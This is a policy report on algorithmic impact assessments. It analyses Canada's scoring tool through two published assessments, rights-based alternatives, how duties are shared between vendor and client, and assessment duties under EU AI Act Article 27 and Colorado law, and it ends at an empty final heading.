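The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists 28 June 2023 as the assessment's release date. The results come from version 0.10.0 of the tool, which predates the June 2025 update. That version had around 80 questions and took at least 35 minutes to complete, according to the introduction to the online form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*.

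In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the model has a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. It got no deduction, so its current score is also 30, which put it at Level I. On the October 2025 scale, 30 points would be 18 percent, which is also Level I, although the questions have changed too much for an exact comparison.

Eighteen of the 30 points come from the data questions. The model uses personal information, combines several sources and connects to other IT systems, each of which added four points. The form asks about five kinds of harm, including harm to rights and to the environment. The department gave all five the lowest rating, and each rating added one point. It also judged the effects of the decisions to be reversible and brief.

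The department gave little justification for these ratings. To explain its rating of the effect on rights and freedoms, it wrote a paragraph about reducing the backlog so that officers can concentrate on important cases, which doesn't mention any rights. It used the same paragraph to explain its rating on equality, dignity and privacy, to explain why it expected the effects to be brief, and to describe the public benefits. None of this affected the score, because the written answers carry no points.

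The explanation for the economic rating is more informative and more worrying. The department reports that the model is 90 percent accurate at spotting claims that need no change, and that the worst case is a person who was owed more money but whose claim the model labeled "no change." The figure could mean that 90 percent of the claims labeled "no change" really need none. In that case, one in ten should have led to a different payment, and some of those people are owed money. Or it could mean that the model finds 90 percent of the claims that need no change, in which case it doesn't measure how many other claims the model wrongly labels "no change." A reader needs to know which meaning is right, and how many of the mistakes are underpayments, before accepting "little to no impact" on people's economic interests.

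Two answers also seem to conflict. In the data questions, the department answered that the system would interface with other IT systems. In the privacy questions, it answered that the information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other, and that second answer earned a mitigation point. The form doesn't explain the difference, though there may be a good reason for it.

Level I may still be the right result, because the model deals with old claims, people can challenge a decision, and an officer does the recalculation if a claimant asks about the file. But Level I also meant the department did not need an expert to review any of these answers.

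### Weaknesses in the arithmetic

Because the risk points are added together, low scores in some areas can offset a high score in another. A system with all 52 impact points and no others would score 31 percent, which is Level II. Every real system also scores points in other areas. The Employment Insurance model collected 21 points outside the impact area, and adding these to the 52 gives 73 points, or 43 percent, which is still Level II. This is only a rough test, because the two figures come from different versions of the tool. A department could let such a system decide cases without a human, even if it had rated every harm as very high. Yet the Directive describes Level IV decisions as often having irreversible and perpetual effects.

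This is probably rare. Systems that make serious decisions tend to use sensitive data and attract public scrutiny, so they score points in several areas. A department can also do more than its level requires. Still, the formula sets no minimum level for systems with serious effects, and one would be easy to add. For example, any rating of "very high impact" could put a system at Level III or above, whatever its total score.

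Mitigation points can also offset one another. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 75 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still pass 60 with the other 65. The 15 percent deduction applies to the whole raw score, so a department that earns it by keeping excellent logs and protecting its data well also reduces its points for possible harm to people's health, which the logs may do nothing to prevent.

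The single threshold makes this worse. Most mitigation answers in the Employment Insurance assessment were worth one or two points. If the current weights are similar, one "yes" can move a system with a raw score of 90 over the threshold and cut its score by 13.5 points. Safeguards don't lower the score until the system reaches the threshold, and adding more after that doesn't lower it further. The result is also somewhat circular, because a department that promises many safeguards can reach a lower level, where the Directive requires fewer of them.

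Missing information can make a system look less risky than it is. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells users who do not know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no points, but not for risk questions. A team that does not know whether the effects of a wrong decision would last for weeks or years should, on this instruction, choose the answer for brief effects. The problem matters most for purchased software, since the vendor may hold the missing information. The 2025 questionnaire reduces the problem in places. For instance, departments can answer "unsure" when asked whether the training data contains biases that could lead to discrimination, and must then explain why. It would be more cautious to give unknown risks the highest score until someone finds the answer.

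According to the introduction to version 0.10.0, users can run the tool as often as they need, and the government does not store their answers. Repeated runs help a team see early on which design choices raise the risk. But a team can also adjust doubtful answers until the level drops, and only the final version becomes public. Expert reviewers are supposed to check the answers and confirm the level before they do anything else, but only from Level II upwards, so a system that reaches Level I through a wrong answer avoids that check.

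### Rating each right separately

Assessors who start from fundamental rights avoid some of these problems by not adding unlike things together. Alessandro Mantelero, a professor at the Politecnico di Torino, has developed this approach for AI. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note published by the European Commission, gives expert advice to researchers who apply for EU funding and to the experts who review the ethics of their projects. The note states that it is not official EU guidance.

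Mantelero separates planning and identifying risks from analysing and managing them, and provides one questionnaire for researchers and another for reviewers. The assessor has to think about particular rights from the start. In one of Mantelero's examples, a biased system for personalised medicine could affect the rights to health and non-discrimination. A companion robot that teaches children raises issues about education, the rights of the child and freedom of thought. Canada's questionnaire is much coarser, with one rating for "rights or freedoms" as a whole and another that combines equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. A department worried about privacy but not equality therefore has to give a single answer covering both.

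The Catalan Data Protection Authority has turned a closely related method into free software. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the program came out on 7 October 2026 and follows a model that a working group led by Mantelero had produced by January 2025. The user describes the system and selects the rights it affects. Each right then gets four risk ratings. The user adds mitigation measures, and the program recalculates the risk that remains with them in place (the residual risk).

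The hiring tool sold by Pellworth, the fictitious vendor, affects applicants' right to non-discrimination, because it ranks people with long career gaps low, and their right to data protection, because it processes their CVs. If Pellworth encrypts the CVs, it has a reason to lower the data protection risk, but the discrimination risk stays the same, and a client can see this in the results. Under the Canadian formula, the same privacy measure would count towards a reduction in the overall risk score.

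Rating each right separately also has weaknesses. The assessor chooses which rights to rate, so a right that the assessor overlooks gets no rating. Canada's fixed questions, by contrast, require every department to give an answer on health, even if the answer is poor. With separate ratings, the assessor also judges how far each measure reduces the risk, so an optimistic firm can understate the residual risk for each right. Rijo reports that the Catalan authority itself warns that the results "depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization".

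People also disagree about how long the checklist should be. The Politecnico di Torino says the Catalan model's four trial cases showed that assessors don't need long checklists. A shorter form may well leave them more time to think about the system. But the university employs the professor who led the work, and four cases are too few to show what assessors miss without a long checklist.

### The argument over numbers

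A government that runs hundreds of programmes needs a way to decide which systems deserve more scrutiny. Dawn Hall, one of the Secretariat officials who oversee the Canadian tool, defended the score to Kaye as an important way to match the strictness of the requirements to the risk. A profile of separate ratings doesn't determine the requirements by itself. If a system poses a high risk to one right and low risks to five others, someone still has to decide whether it needs a human decision-maker or a second reviewer, and different departments might decide differently. With a published formula, departments that give the same answers get the same duties.

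Numerical scores also help the auditor. Anyone can add up the points in the Employment Insurance assessment and confirm that they come to 30. If one answer is wrong, the auditor can correct it and see whether the level changes. A conclusion that an official reached by weighing everything together is much harder to test.

Kaye argues that ratings from tools like Canada's can create risks of their own when people make errors or misread the results, especially if there is little guidance. A particular worry is that a score strips a legal idea such as disparate impact of its context. A more basic problem is that the total combines different kinds of things, such as four points for connecting to other IT systems and one point for the effect on people's health, so it doesn't measure an amount of harm. A system that scores 60 may be no more dangerous than one that scores 30.

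Hall's argument still holds despite these objections, because a formula can sort systems reasonably well without measuring harm. But the objections are reasons not to use the score for anything other than sorting. The Canadian tool is open source, so a vendor could run it on its own product and advertise "Level I" to clients. Clients would learn very little from that label without seeing the answers behind it and knowing which version of the tool the vendor used.

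The most useful information is often found outside the score. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia whom Kaye interviewed, has criticised the Canadian process but was surprised by one assessment, of a tool that sorts applications to an international youth work programme. Canada's immigration department had published its Gender-based Analysis Plus alongside the form. Tao and other lawyers learned from the analysis that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the department categorises applicants. Lawyers had previously asked for such analyses with little success.

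## Who completes the assessment, the vendor or the client?

Canadian federal departments complete the assessment themselves, even for software they buy. Staff then have to answer questions about training data the department didn't collect and code it may never have seen. A vendor that assesses its own product knows how the product works but has to guess what clients will do with it. For most purchased systems, the vendor and the client both have to contribute, and under ISO/IEC 42005 they can write separate assessments. According to CMS, each organisation's assessment should state its role, such as data provider, model developer or service provider.

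### What each side knows

Pellworth, the fictitious vendor, knows what it trained its ranking model on and how each version performed in tests. The bank knows who applies for its jobs, how recruiters use the ranked list, and what happens to people they reject.

| Part of the assessment | What Pellworth can answer | What the bank can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the score predicts | Why it wants a ranking, and how it chose interviewees before |
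| Data | Where the training applications came from, and what they lack | How its own applicants differ from those in the training data |
| Performance | Test results for each version | Results on its own past applications |
| Affected people | Which groups ranked low in tests | Which groups apply, and what a lost interview costs them |
| Misuse | Which uses it has not tested | How far down the list recruiters read |
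| Safeguards | Logs, alerts and settings in the software | Training, second readings and appeals |

Some of the most important answers need facts from both the vendor and the client. In Pellworth's latest test, 16 percent of applicants with a long career gap reached the top fifth, against 20 percent of all applicants, so their rate was 80 percent of the overall rate. But if the bank's recruiters read only fifty names out of four hundred, applicants must reach the top eighth to be seen, and the relative difference there is probably larger. If scores in the group and in the whole pool follow bell curves of the same width, about 9.6 percent of applicants with a long career gap would reach the top eighth, which is 77 percent of the overall rate of 12.5 percent. With a cut-off at the top twentieth, their rate would be 72 percent of the overall rate. Pellworth can easily calculate the real figures,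 but only if the bank tells it the cut-off, which the bank might not think to mention.

Pellworth should therefore give the bank the version number, the test results with the underlying counts, the known failures, and the uses it has not tested. The bank should tell Pellworth its cut-off and the likely mix of applicants before launch, and pass on complaints afterwards.

The vendor and the client can share the work, but they don't necessarily share responsibility in the same proportions. Cutter's *Explain Yourself* points out that under both the EU's data protection law and its AI Act, the organisation that uses a system to make a decision has to explain that decision, even if another firm built the system. The bank will therefore need Pellworth's help long after the sale, and it should secure that help in the contract.

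### Products built on another company's model

Many vendors are themselves clients of developers whose general-purpose models they build into their products. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is trained for a wide range of tasks. Pellworth relies on one to process CVs, and the bank may not know this.

Standard Intelligence's *GPAI integration*, a compliance guide for firms that build on general-purpose AI models, describes what a firm should do when the model's developer will not disclose something. The firm should fill the gap as far as it can with its own testing and monitoring, then record the remaining risk and have a named manager decide whether to accept it. It should also keep a register of the developer's disclosures and treat repeated refusals as a reason to choose a more open supplier.

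Testing is a good substitute for disclosure when the harm would show up in the output. Pellworth doesn't need to see the training text to check whether two CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name get different scores. But Pellworth couldn't use such a test to find out whether the developer had permission to use that text.

Updates are harder to manage. Suppose the developer replaces the language model. Pellworth repeats its test and finds that the share of people with career gaps in the top fifth has dropped from 16 to 13 percent. Pellworth has promised to suspend the tool if the share falls below 14 percent. If it can stay on the old model while it retrains its own, the bank's applicants are no worse off. But if the developer switches the old model off after two weeks, Pellworth has only that long to retrain, retest and warn its client, and it may have promised the client a month's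 notice. A vendor shouldn't promise more notice than its own supplier gives, and a client should ask how much notice that is.

### From tender to contract

Following the standard can help a vendor stand out in tenders, according to CMS, so vendors have a commercial reason to offer an assessment. If a client asks only whether an assessment exists, almost every vendor will say yes. The client learns more by asking which version the vendor tested, which groups the system performed worst for, what the vendor has not tested, and whose general-purpose model the product uses. It should ask before choosing a supplier, because it has less leverage after signing.

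Public buyers often don't reach this question. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use* (2026) analyses AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77 percent of the provisions, transparency 5.3 percent, and fairness and accountability 2.4 percent. Because these are shares of provisions, the share of contracts with a fairness clause may be higher. Even so, agencies may never ask a vendor about bias testing, access to training data or how the model reaches its results.

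Some contracts run for a decade or more, so a weak one can last a long time. It can also spread through cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and other governments adopt it without running their own competition. A small town saves money this way, but its contract lacks anything the first buyer forgot to ask for. The Federation of American Scientists recommends standard clauses on responsible AI, closer review of riskier purchases, and a vendor fact sheet as a condition of winning or renewing a contract. The fact sheet is particularly useful at renewal because the product may have changed a great deal since the first sale.

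As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance told departments to consult their lawyers before developing or buying a system, and to check whether a licence or trade secret would limit their ability to test it. The guidance also said that contracts with vendors should include privacy clauses.

A useful contract for the bank would include the assessment in its terms, so that a false statement in it is a breach. It would let the bank test the tool on its own past applications, let an outside auditor examine it, and let the bank leave without penalty if the results are bad. The bank also needs notice of changes, and it is easy to define those too narrowly. In its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Government of Canada requires a new assessment when a department upgrades a system's analytical capabilities, applies it to different people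 or uses it for another service. It doesn't require one for security patches or for retraining that has no significant effect on how the system works. But a client can't tell whether retraining had a significant effect without seeing test results. The contract should therefore require the vendor to report every retraining, with test results, rather than only the ones it considers significant.

Clients also need their own record of versions. In *Statement 7*, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends version control so that staff can identify the state an AI system was in when it produced a decision. Agencies must capture this information for third-party tools too. If a rejected applicant complains six months later, the bank may learn little about the version that ranked them by testing the current one.

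Refusing to buy is the client's strongest sanction, but it works only if the client can judge the vendor's answers and has an alternative to the vendor's product. The client can instead buy a trial on past applications, where a bad ranking won't deprive anyone of a job, before deciding on the full contract, and sign it only if the results are satisfactory.

### An assessment as the price of data: the NHS scheme

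A data holder can also require an assessment. The NHS AI Lab, part of England's health service, planned a National Medical Imaging Platform, a large collection of scans that researchers and companies could use to train and test AI. The Lab asked the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, to design an assessment that applicants would have to complete before they received the scans.

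The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) describes the process. Applicants complete an exercise about their project, then discuss it with members of the public at a workshop. They revise the assessment based on the discussion and submit it to a Data Access Committee, which can question it and decides whether they get the data. The assessment is then due to be published, and the team should update it as the project develops.

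The design addresses a problem that a vendor's own assessment usually leaves unsolved. The developer of a scan-reading tool may have no patients and, early on, no clients, so nobody in the firm can speak for the people affected. The workshop includes some of those people while the developer can still change the tool. The committee can also withhold something the applicant needs.

There is little sign that anyone ran the scheme in full. The 2021 agreement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *MoU for algorithmic impact assessment project*, left the platform conditional, referring to the steps to take "if" the Lab were to set it up. In February 2022 the institute reported in *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* that the Lab had committed to a trial. Slides by Ipsos (2022), the research company that ran a related public dialogue, date that trial from spring 2022. But *Learning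 From International Comparators of National Medical Imaging Initiatives for AI Development*, a study published in January 2024, still treats the platform as something to be built.

NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, a web page last edited in February 2026, describes the assessment as "being trialled" for collections such as the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database, but a notice on the page describes the whole programme as completed. Neither the NHS nor the institute appears to have published results, or an assessment that went through every stage. Digital Health's *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* reports that the government also cut the Lab's funding by that amount, though there is no evidence that the cut ended the trial. The scheme is therefore a carefully worked-out proposal, without published results to support claims about how well it works.

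### A client assesses a vendor's product: Knockri

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wanted to try a hiring tool from a company called Knockri on about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs. As the client, it had to assess the tool under its own rules. The Government of Canada's portal lists the completed assessment as released on 28 February 2024.

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, candidates record spoken answers to set questions, and the tool turns the recordings into text. A language model then picks out the work-related behaviours in each answer and compares them with a list for that question. If the list has eight behaviours and the candidate mentions six, the score is 75 percent. The overall score is the average across questions. Candidates could ask for an in-person interview instead, and a human resources adviser was to review everyone's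 results.

The assessment put the pilot at Level I, the lowest level. The pilot had 33 risk points, and its 37 mitigation points were enough for the 15 percent deduction, which lowered the score to 28. A department would need 62 mitigation points for the deduction today, because the maximum on the Secretariat's May 2026 scoring page is 77, two more than in October 2025.

Much of the evidence about the product came from its vendor, Knockri. The Secretariat called algorithmic bias a "minimal concern" because Knockri had not trained the model on human ratings of interviews, its documents showed equal performance across demographic groups, and the model would not change once in use. The Secretariat didn't publish the testing information, so readers can't check the claim about equal performance. The last reason is partly mistaken, because a fixed model can still become less accurate if it is used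 on different people or if candidates learn what to say.

The Secretariat did plan its own tests. People would independently score a sample of the interviews, and staff would compare scores across demographic groups where this was technically feasible. These are the right tests for a client to run, because the client has the real candidates, while Knockri's documents can only describe other candidates. But the results would come from the pilot, after the Secretariat had settled the impact level.

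Surprisingly, the answers that depended on the client's own knowledge are among the weakest. The Secretariat justified "little to no impact" on economic interests by arguing that those interests depend mainly on labour market conditions and that the selection method doesn't change the number of vacancies. That is true of candidates as a group, but an individual can still lose a job because of a wrong score. The Secretariat also answered that the system would make no assessments requiring judgement, although the tool scores interviews in place of a human interviewer.

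Some answers conflict with the explanations beside them. The Secretariat answered "No" when asked whether the system used personal information as input, yet it described collecting candidates' voices and email addresses. A "Yes" added four points in the Employment Insurance assessment, which used the same version of the questionnaire. The Secretariat also received a mitigation point for having undertaken a privacy assessment that it expected to finish in April 2024, two months after the release date. It received another for removing identifying details from the data, but the method it described was deleting the data after five years. Correcting the personal-information answer would raise the risk score to 37 points, or 22 percent on the current scale, which is still Level I. At that level, no expert had to review the answers, as was also the case for the Employment Insurance model.

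The privacy assessment includes much more about what could go wrong than the algorithmic impact assessment does. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations* lists nine risks, including bias related to disability or cultural differences, inaccurate scores, and criteria that candidates may not be able to understand or challenge. The Secretariat also did not know whether data travelling between Knockri and the government would be encrypted, although it later listed encryption among the safeguards. It expected the safeguards together to reduce the privacy risks to a low or acceptable level.

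### Trade secrets

The Secretariat recorded that Knockri's algorithm was a trade secret, which added three risk points, but it also praised the product's "transparency". The two are compatible because the client could see which behaviours the software had found in each answer without seeing the code that found them. But a breakdown of one candidate's score doesn't show whether the software misses more behaviours when candidates speak with a particular accent.

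Vendors have some good reasons for secrecy. A rival could copy published code, and applicants who knew what a hiring tool rewards could tailor their answers to it. Reisman and colleagues wanted public agencies to make vendors waive trade secrecy over testing and validation. The Ada Lovelace Institute expects companies to be reluctant to share commercial details and thinks regulators will need to give them incentives.

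A less drastic answer is tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts. Pellworth might divide its material like this:

| Reader | What Pellworth discloses | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants and the public | What the score predicts, the kinds of information it uses, results by group, and how to complain | Code, training data and detailed scoring rules |
| The bank, under a confidentiality agreement | The full assessment, test reports, known failures and suppliers | Code and training data |
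| An auditor, in a secure setting | Everything needed to repeat the tests, including code and data | Nothing relevant to the audit |

Pellworth loses little by disclosing the top row, because a rival gains almost nothing from learning that the score predicts recruiters' invitations. That information is very useful to an applicant or a journalist. In the health-care case, too, the crucial fact was that the software predicted spending, which a vendor could disclose without releasing any code. A client should be suspicious of a vendor that calls its target or its error rates a trade secret.

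When auditors get confidential access, everyone else has to trust a check they can't repeat. The confidentiality agreement should therefore protect the code and data but leave the auditor free to publish the findings, including bad ones. If Pellworth can veto the report, the bank can't tell whether the audit found no problems or Pellworth suppressed the findings.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to individuals' requests in February 2025, when it ruled in a case about automated credit assessment that a person is entitled to an explanation of how the system used their data. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) summarizes the ruling as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it". A company that wants to withhold the information as a trade secret must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which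 weighs the company's interest against the person's right of access. Crowell's *Europe's highest court compels disclosure of automated decision making procedures and principles* also discusses this balance.

Canada settles access in advance, through the licence. In the 2023 Directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required departments using proprietary software to obtain and safeguard every released version. The law firm Osler told vendors to expect to hand over a copy. The access clause, then numbered 6.2.5, is now 6.2.6. Under the Government of Canada's November 2024 draft amendment, the government keeps the right to access and test a proprietary system when a specific audit, investigation, enforcement action or court case requires it. The government can also authorise outsiders to review and audit the software. Safeguards against unauthorised disclosure protect the vendor.

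This is a strong right, but the Directive binds departments, so a vendor has to cooperate only if the department has put the same terms in the contract. The right also depends on there being a specific audit or proceeding, so a department that wants to test each new version routinely needs a separate clause. It needs another clause for access to the training data and the vendor's own test records, which the access clause does not mention.

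The hardest case is a product that relies on another company's general-purpose model. If Pellworth sold its tool to a Canadian department, it could hand over its own ranking model but not the language model the tool uses, which runs on another company's servers. The department could test the two models together from the outside. To examine the language model itself, it would need the agreement of that model's developer, which is not a party to the contract.

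## What must be shown to regulators?

A client's access to an assessment depends on its contract, while a regulator's depends on the law. Laws combine four duties in different ways: to carry out an assessment, to keep it, to file it with an authority, and to publish it. A firm that only has to carry out and keep an assessment can keep it private until an official asks for it. A firm with a filing duty may owe the regulator the whole document, or only a signed statement that the document exists. Unless the law also requires publication, the people affected may never see the assessments an authority holds.

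| Law | Who is bound | Carry out | Keep | File | Publish | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 (from 2 December 2027) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and clients using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Yes, before first use | Must keep it current; no set period | Yes, the completed template | A summary, for most public authorities | No |
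| Colorado's 2024 Act (repealed before it took effect) | Clients, with information from developers | Yes, at least yearly | Three years after last use | Only if the attorney general asked | No | No |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Developers and clients | No | Other compliance records, for three years | No | No | No |
| California's privacy regulations (since 1 January 2026) | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | Yes | Five years, or as long as the activity lasts if longer | A summary and a signed attestation; the full report on request | No | No |
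| US memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | Federal agencies | Yes, for "high-impact" AI | Yes, with updates | Not routinely | No, only a list of AI uses | No, but an internal reviewer |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (since 22 January 2026) | Businesses offering "high-impact" AI | Must make an effort to | Records of safety measures | No | No | No |

New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an independent auditor to check the tool for bias, but not to review an impact assessment. Canada's Directive requires more publication than any law in the table, because federal departments must release the completed questionnaire.

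### Who must assess under Article 27

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some clients to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, calls it one of the most contentious parts of the Act. The European Commission left it out of its original proposal, the European Parliament added it, and member states contested it.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, must assess any system on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), except those for critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, these private firms are those with tasks in the public interest, in areas such as education, healthcare, social services, housing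 and the administration of justice. Other organisations must do so only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

Under these rules, the fictitious Irish bank that uses Pellworth's hiring tool doesn't have to carry out an FRIA, even though hiring is on the high-risk list, because the bank is a private company and ranking job applicants isn't credit scoring. It would need one for software that scores loan applicants. A county council that used the same Pellworth tool to fill clerical posts would also need one. An applicant with a long career gap could lose an interview at either employer, but only the council would have had to consider that risk under Article 27. The Spanish consumer organisation CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticises the Article for its limited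 scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

Pellworth itself has no duty under Article 27. As the provider of a high-risk system, it has other duties, which include technical documentation and a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the Act's requirements.

Under the Act, a vendor can keep a listed system out of the high-risk category if it decides that the system poses no significant risk, documents its reasons and registers the system. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed the summary of those reasons from the registration form. The vendor must still keep its reasoning for authorities to request, but the public entry now gives only the legal condition that the vendor relies on. Pellworth could not use this exemption, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

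### What the assessment must contain

Article 27 lists six elements. The right-hand column shows what a fictitious council using Pellworth's tool might write.

| Required element | The council's entry |
|---|---|
| The client's process, and how the system fits into it | The tool ranks applications for clerical posts. Two officers read the top 40 on each list. |
| How long and how often the client will use it | Twelve months from January 2028, for about 15 vacancies. |
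| The people and groups likely to be affected in this setting | About 2,500 applicants, including people returning to work after caring for relatives. |
| The specific risks of harm to them, given the vendor's information | In Pellworth's tests, 16 percent of applicants with long career gaps reached the top fifth. |
| How human oversight works, following the vendor's instructions | An officer reads 30 randomly chosen low-ranked applications a month. |
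| What the client will do if harm occurs, including governance and complaints | The head of personnel can suspend the tool. Rejected applicants can ask for a second reading. |

The list covers the client's own circumstances well. An official reading the council's answers could see that nobody reads past the fortieth name unless an application is in the monthly sample. But the list doesn't require the council to explain why it wants a ranking, or to say whether it considered doing without one. It doesn't require details of the system's accuracy or training data either, so the risk entry is only as good as the information Pellworth supplies.

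Article 27 also does not require the client to consult anyone, so the council could describe the risks to returning carers without speaking to any of them. Gill-Pedro reports that critics faulted the final version for not requiring meaningful engagement with stakeholders.

Under Article 27, the client must notify the authority of the result, but even if the result is bad, the client doesn't have to wait for an answer or get approval before going ahead. EU data protection law is stricter. If a data protection impact assessment shows a high risk that the organisation can't reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

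### Reliance on a vendor's assessment

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In "similar cases", a client may rely on an earlier FRIA, its own or someone else's, or on the provider's existing impact assessment. This makes a vendor's assessment legally useful to its clients, and Pellworth could reasonably market its own assessment as such.

Article 27 doesn't define what counts as a similar case. Pellworth's assessment can't cover the council's own practices, so the council's safest course is probably to take Pellworth's test results and write the rest itself. The council should be suspicious if Pellworth offers a finished FRIA with the client's name left blank.

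The client must update the information when it "considers" that any of the six elements has changed, so a client that never checks for changes may never have a duty to update.

### Filing, publishing and penalties

After the assessment, the client notifies the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) and sends it the completed template. The Act allows an exemption if an authority has let the system onto the market early for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life.

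Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that public authorities must register their use of listed high-risk systems in an EU database, while other clients may do so voluntarily. Registration requires a summary of the findings of the FRIA and, if there is one, of the data protection impact assessment. The council's summary would therefore be public. A private bank would have to file its assessment of a credit-scoring system but would not have to show any of it to borrowers. Police, migration and border authorities register in a part of the database that the public can't see.

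Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can also get access. Under the 2026 amendments, they send their request to the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay and can obtain the documents from the vendor or the client. These bodies can still ask a company directly if other laws give them that power.

The penalties for ignoring Article 27 are less certain than those for other breaches. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaching a list of duties, which includes clients' general duties under Article 26 but not the FRIA. Member states must set penalties for all infringements, so the consequences of skipping an assessment may differ between countries.

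### Overlap with data protection assessments

The council would probably also need a data protection impact assessment, because it would be using software to evaluate people from their personal data. Under the original Act, the FRIA was to "complement" that assessment. Since the amendment, a client can refer to or copy into the FRIA any sections of its data protection assessment that already meet an Article 27 obligation.

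This saves the council from describing its applicants twice. But the council still has to cover all six elements, and a data protection assessment may omit how often the tool runs or who can suspend it. Cross-references also make the filed document harder to check. Article 27 doesn't explicitly require the client to attach the other assessment, so an official could receive a template that cites pages they don't have. If the council later revises those pages, the reference may no longer support the answer. An auditor should ask for dated copies of both documents.

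The amending regulation also helps where evidence about sensitive characteristics is missing. Pellworth, for example, lacks the data to test how its tool treats disabled applicants. The regulation now allows, but does not require, clients that use high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could lead to discrimination. They may use it only if other data would not work, must delete it afterwards, and may not pass it to other parties. The council could therefore run the disability test itself and tell Pellworth the result, but it could not send Pellworth the records.

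### The delay and the draft template

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Its two main stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up their authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

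Some clients may have much longer. If a high-risk system was on the market before December 2027, the Act applies to it only after a significant change to its design. The regulation's explanatory text extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. A private bank that buys an unchanged credit-scoring product in 2029 may therefore not have to complete a FRIA if the vendor first sold that model before December 2027. Vendors have a reason to release products before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor. For systems intended for public authorities, vendors and clients must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

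The Commission's AI Office published a draft of the template on 16 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that the draft follows the order of Article 27 and that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to it. A draft explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's own obligations. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also asked clients to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test the draft on one of their own systems.

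Once the Commission adopts the template, clients will have to use it, and an online version will be available. A common form should let authorities compare assessments, but a client with a good assessment in another format, such as one based on ISO/IEC 42005, will have to transfer its answers to the template. Until the template is final, a vendor can sensibly prepare the facts needed for the six elements, but it shouldn't advertise its paperwork as "FRIA-compliant".

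### Colorado's two laws

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI statute. The Act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, give clients the information needed for an impact assessment, and report to the attorney general discrimination risks they discovered.

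Clients would have had to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data and performance measures, the risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it. Clients would have had to keep it for at least three years after they stopped using the system. The attorney general could demand a copy, but nobody had to file one routinely. Some clients with fewer than 50 employees were exempt, on conditions that included passing on any assessment the developer had given them.

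None of this took effect. Legislators had already postponed the start to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repeals the Act and replaces it from 1 January 2027. According to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the new rules apply when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision about matters such as employment, credit, insurance or healthcare. A ranking can count as material influence, so the rules would cover a Colorado employer that used Pellworth's tool.

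Developers must now give clients documentation that describes:

- the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate ones;
- the categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them;
- known limitations and risks;
- how to use and monitor the tool, and how a person should review its output.

They must also tell clients about material updates within a reasonable time. Clients must tell people about the tool before using it. If the decision goes against someone, the client has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The person can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply defer to the tool.

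Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, a firm usually gets 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected. Enforcement may also start late. The AI company xAI had sued to block the 2024 Act, and the court ordered the attorney general not to act on violations of that Act or any replacement law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Soon after the signing, Davis Wright Tremaine expected the case to continue.

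### Was Colorado right to drop the assessment?

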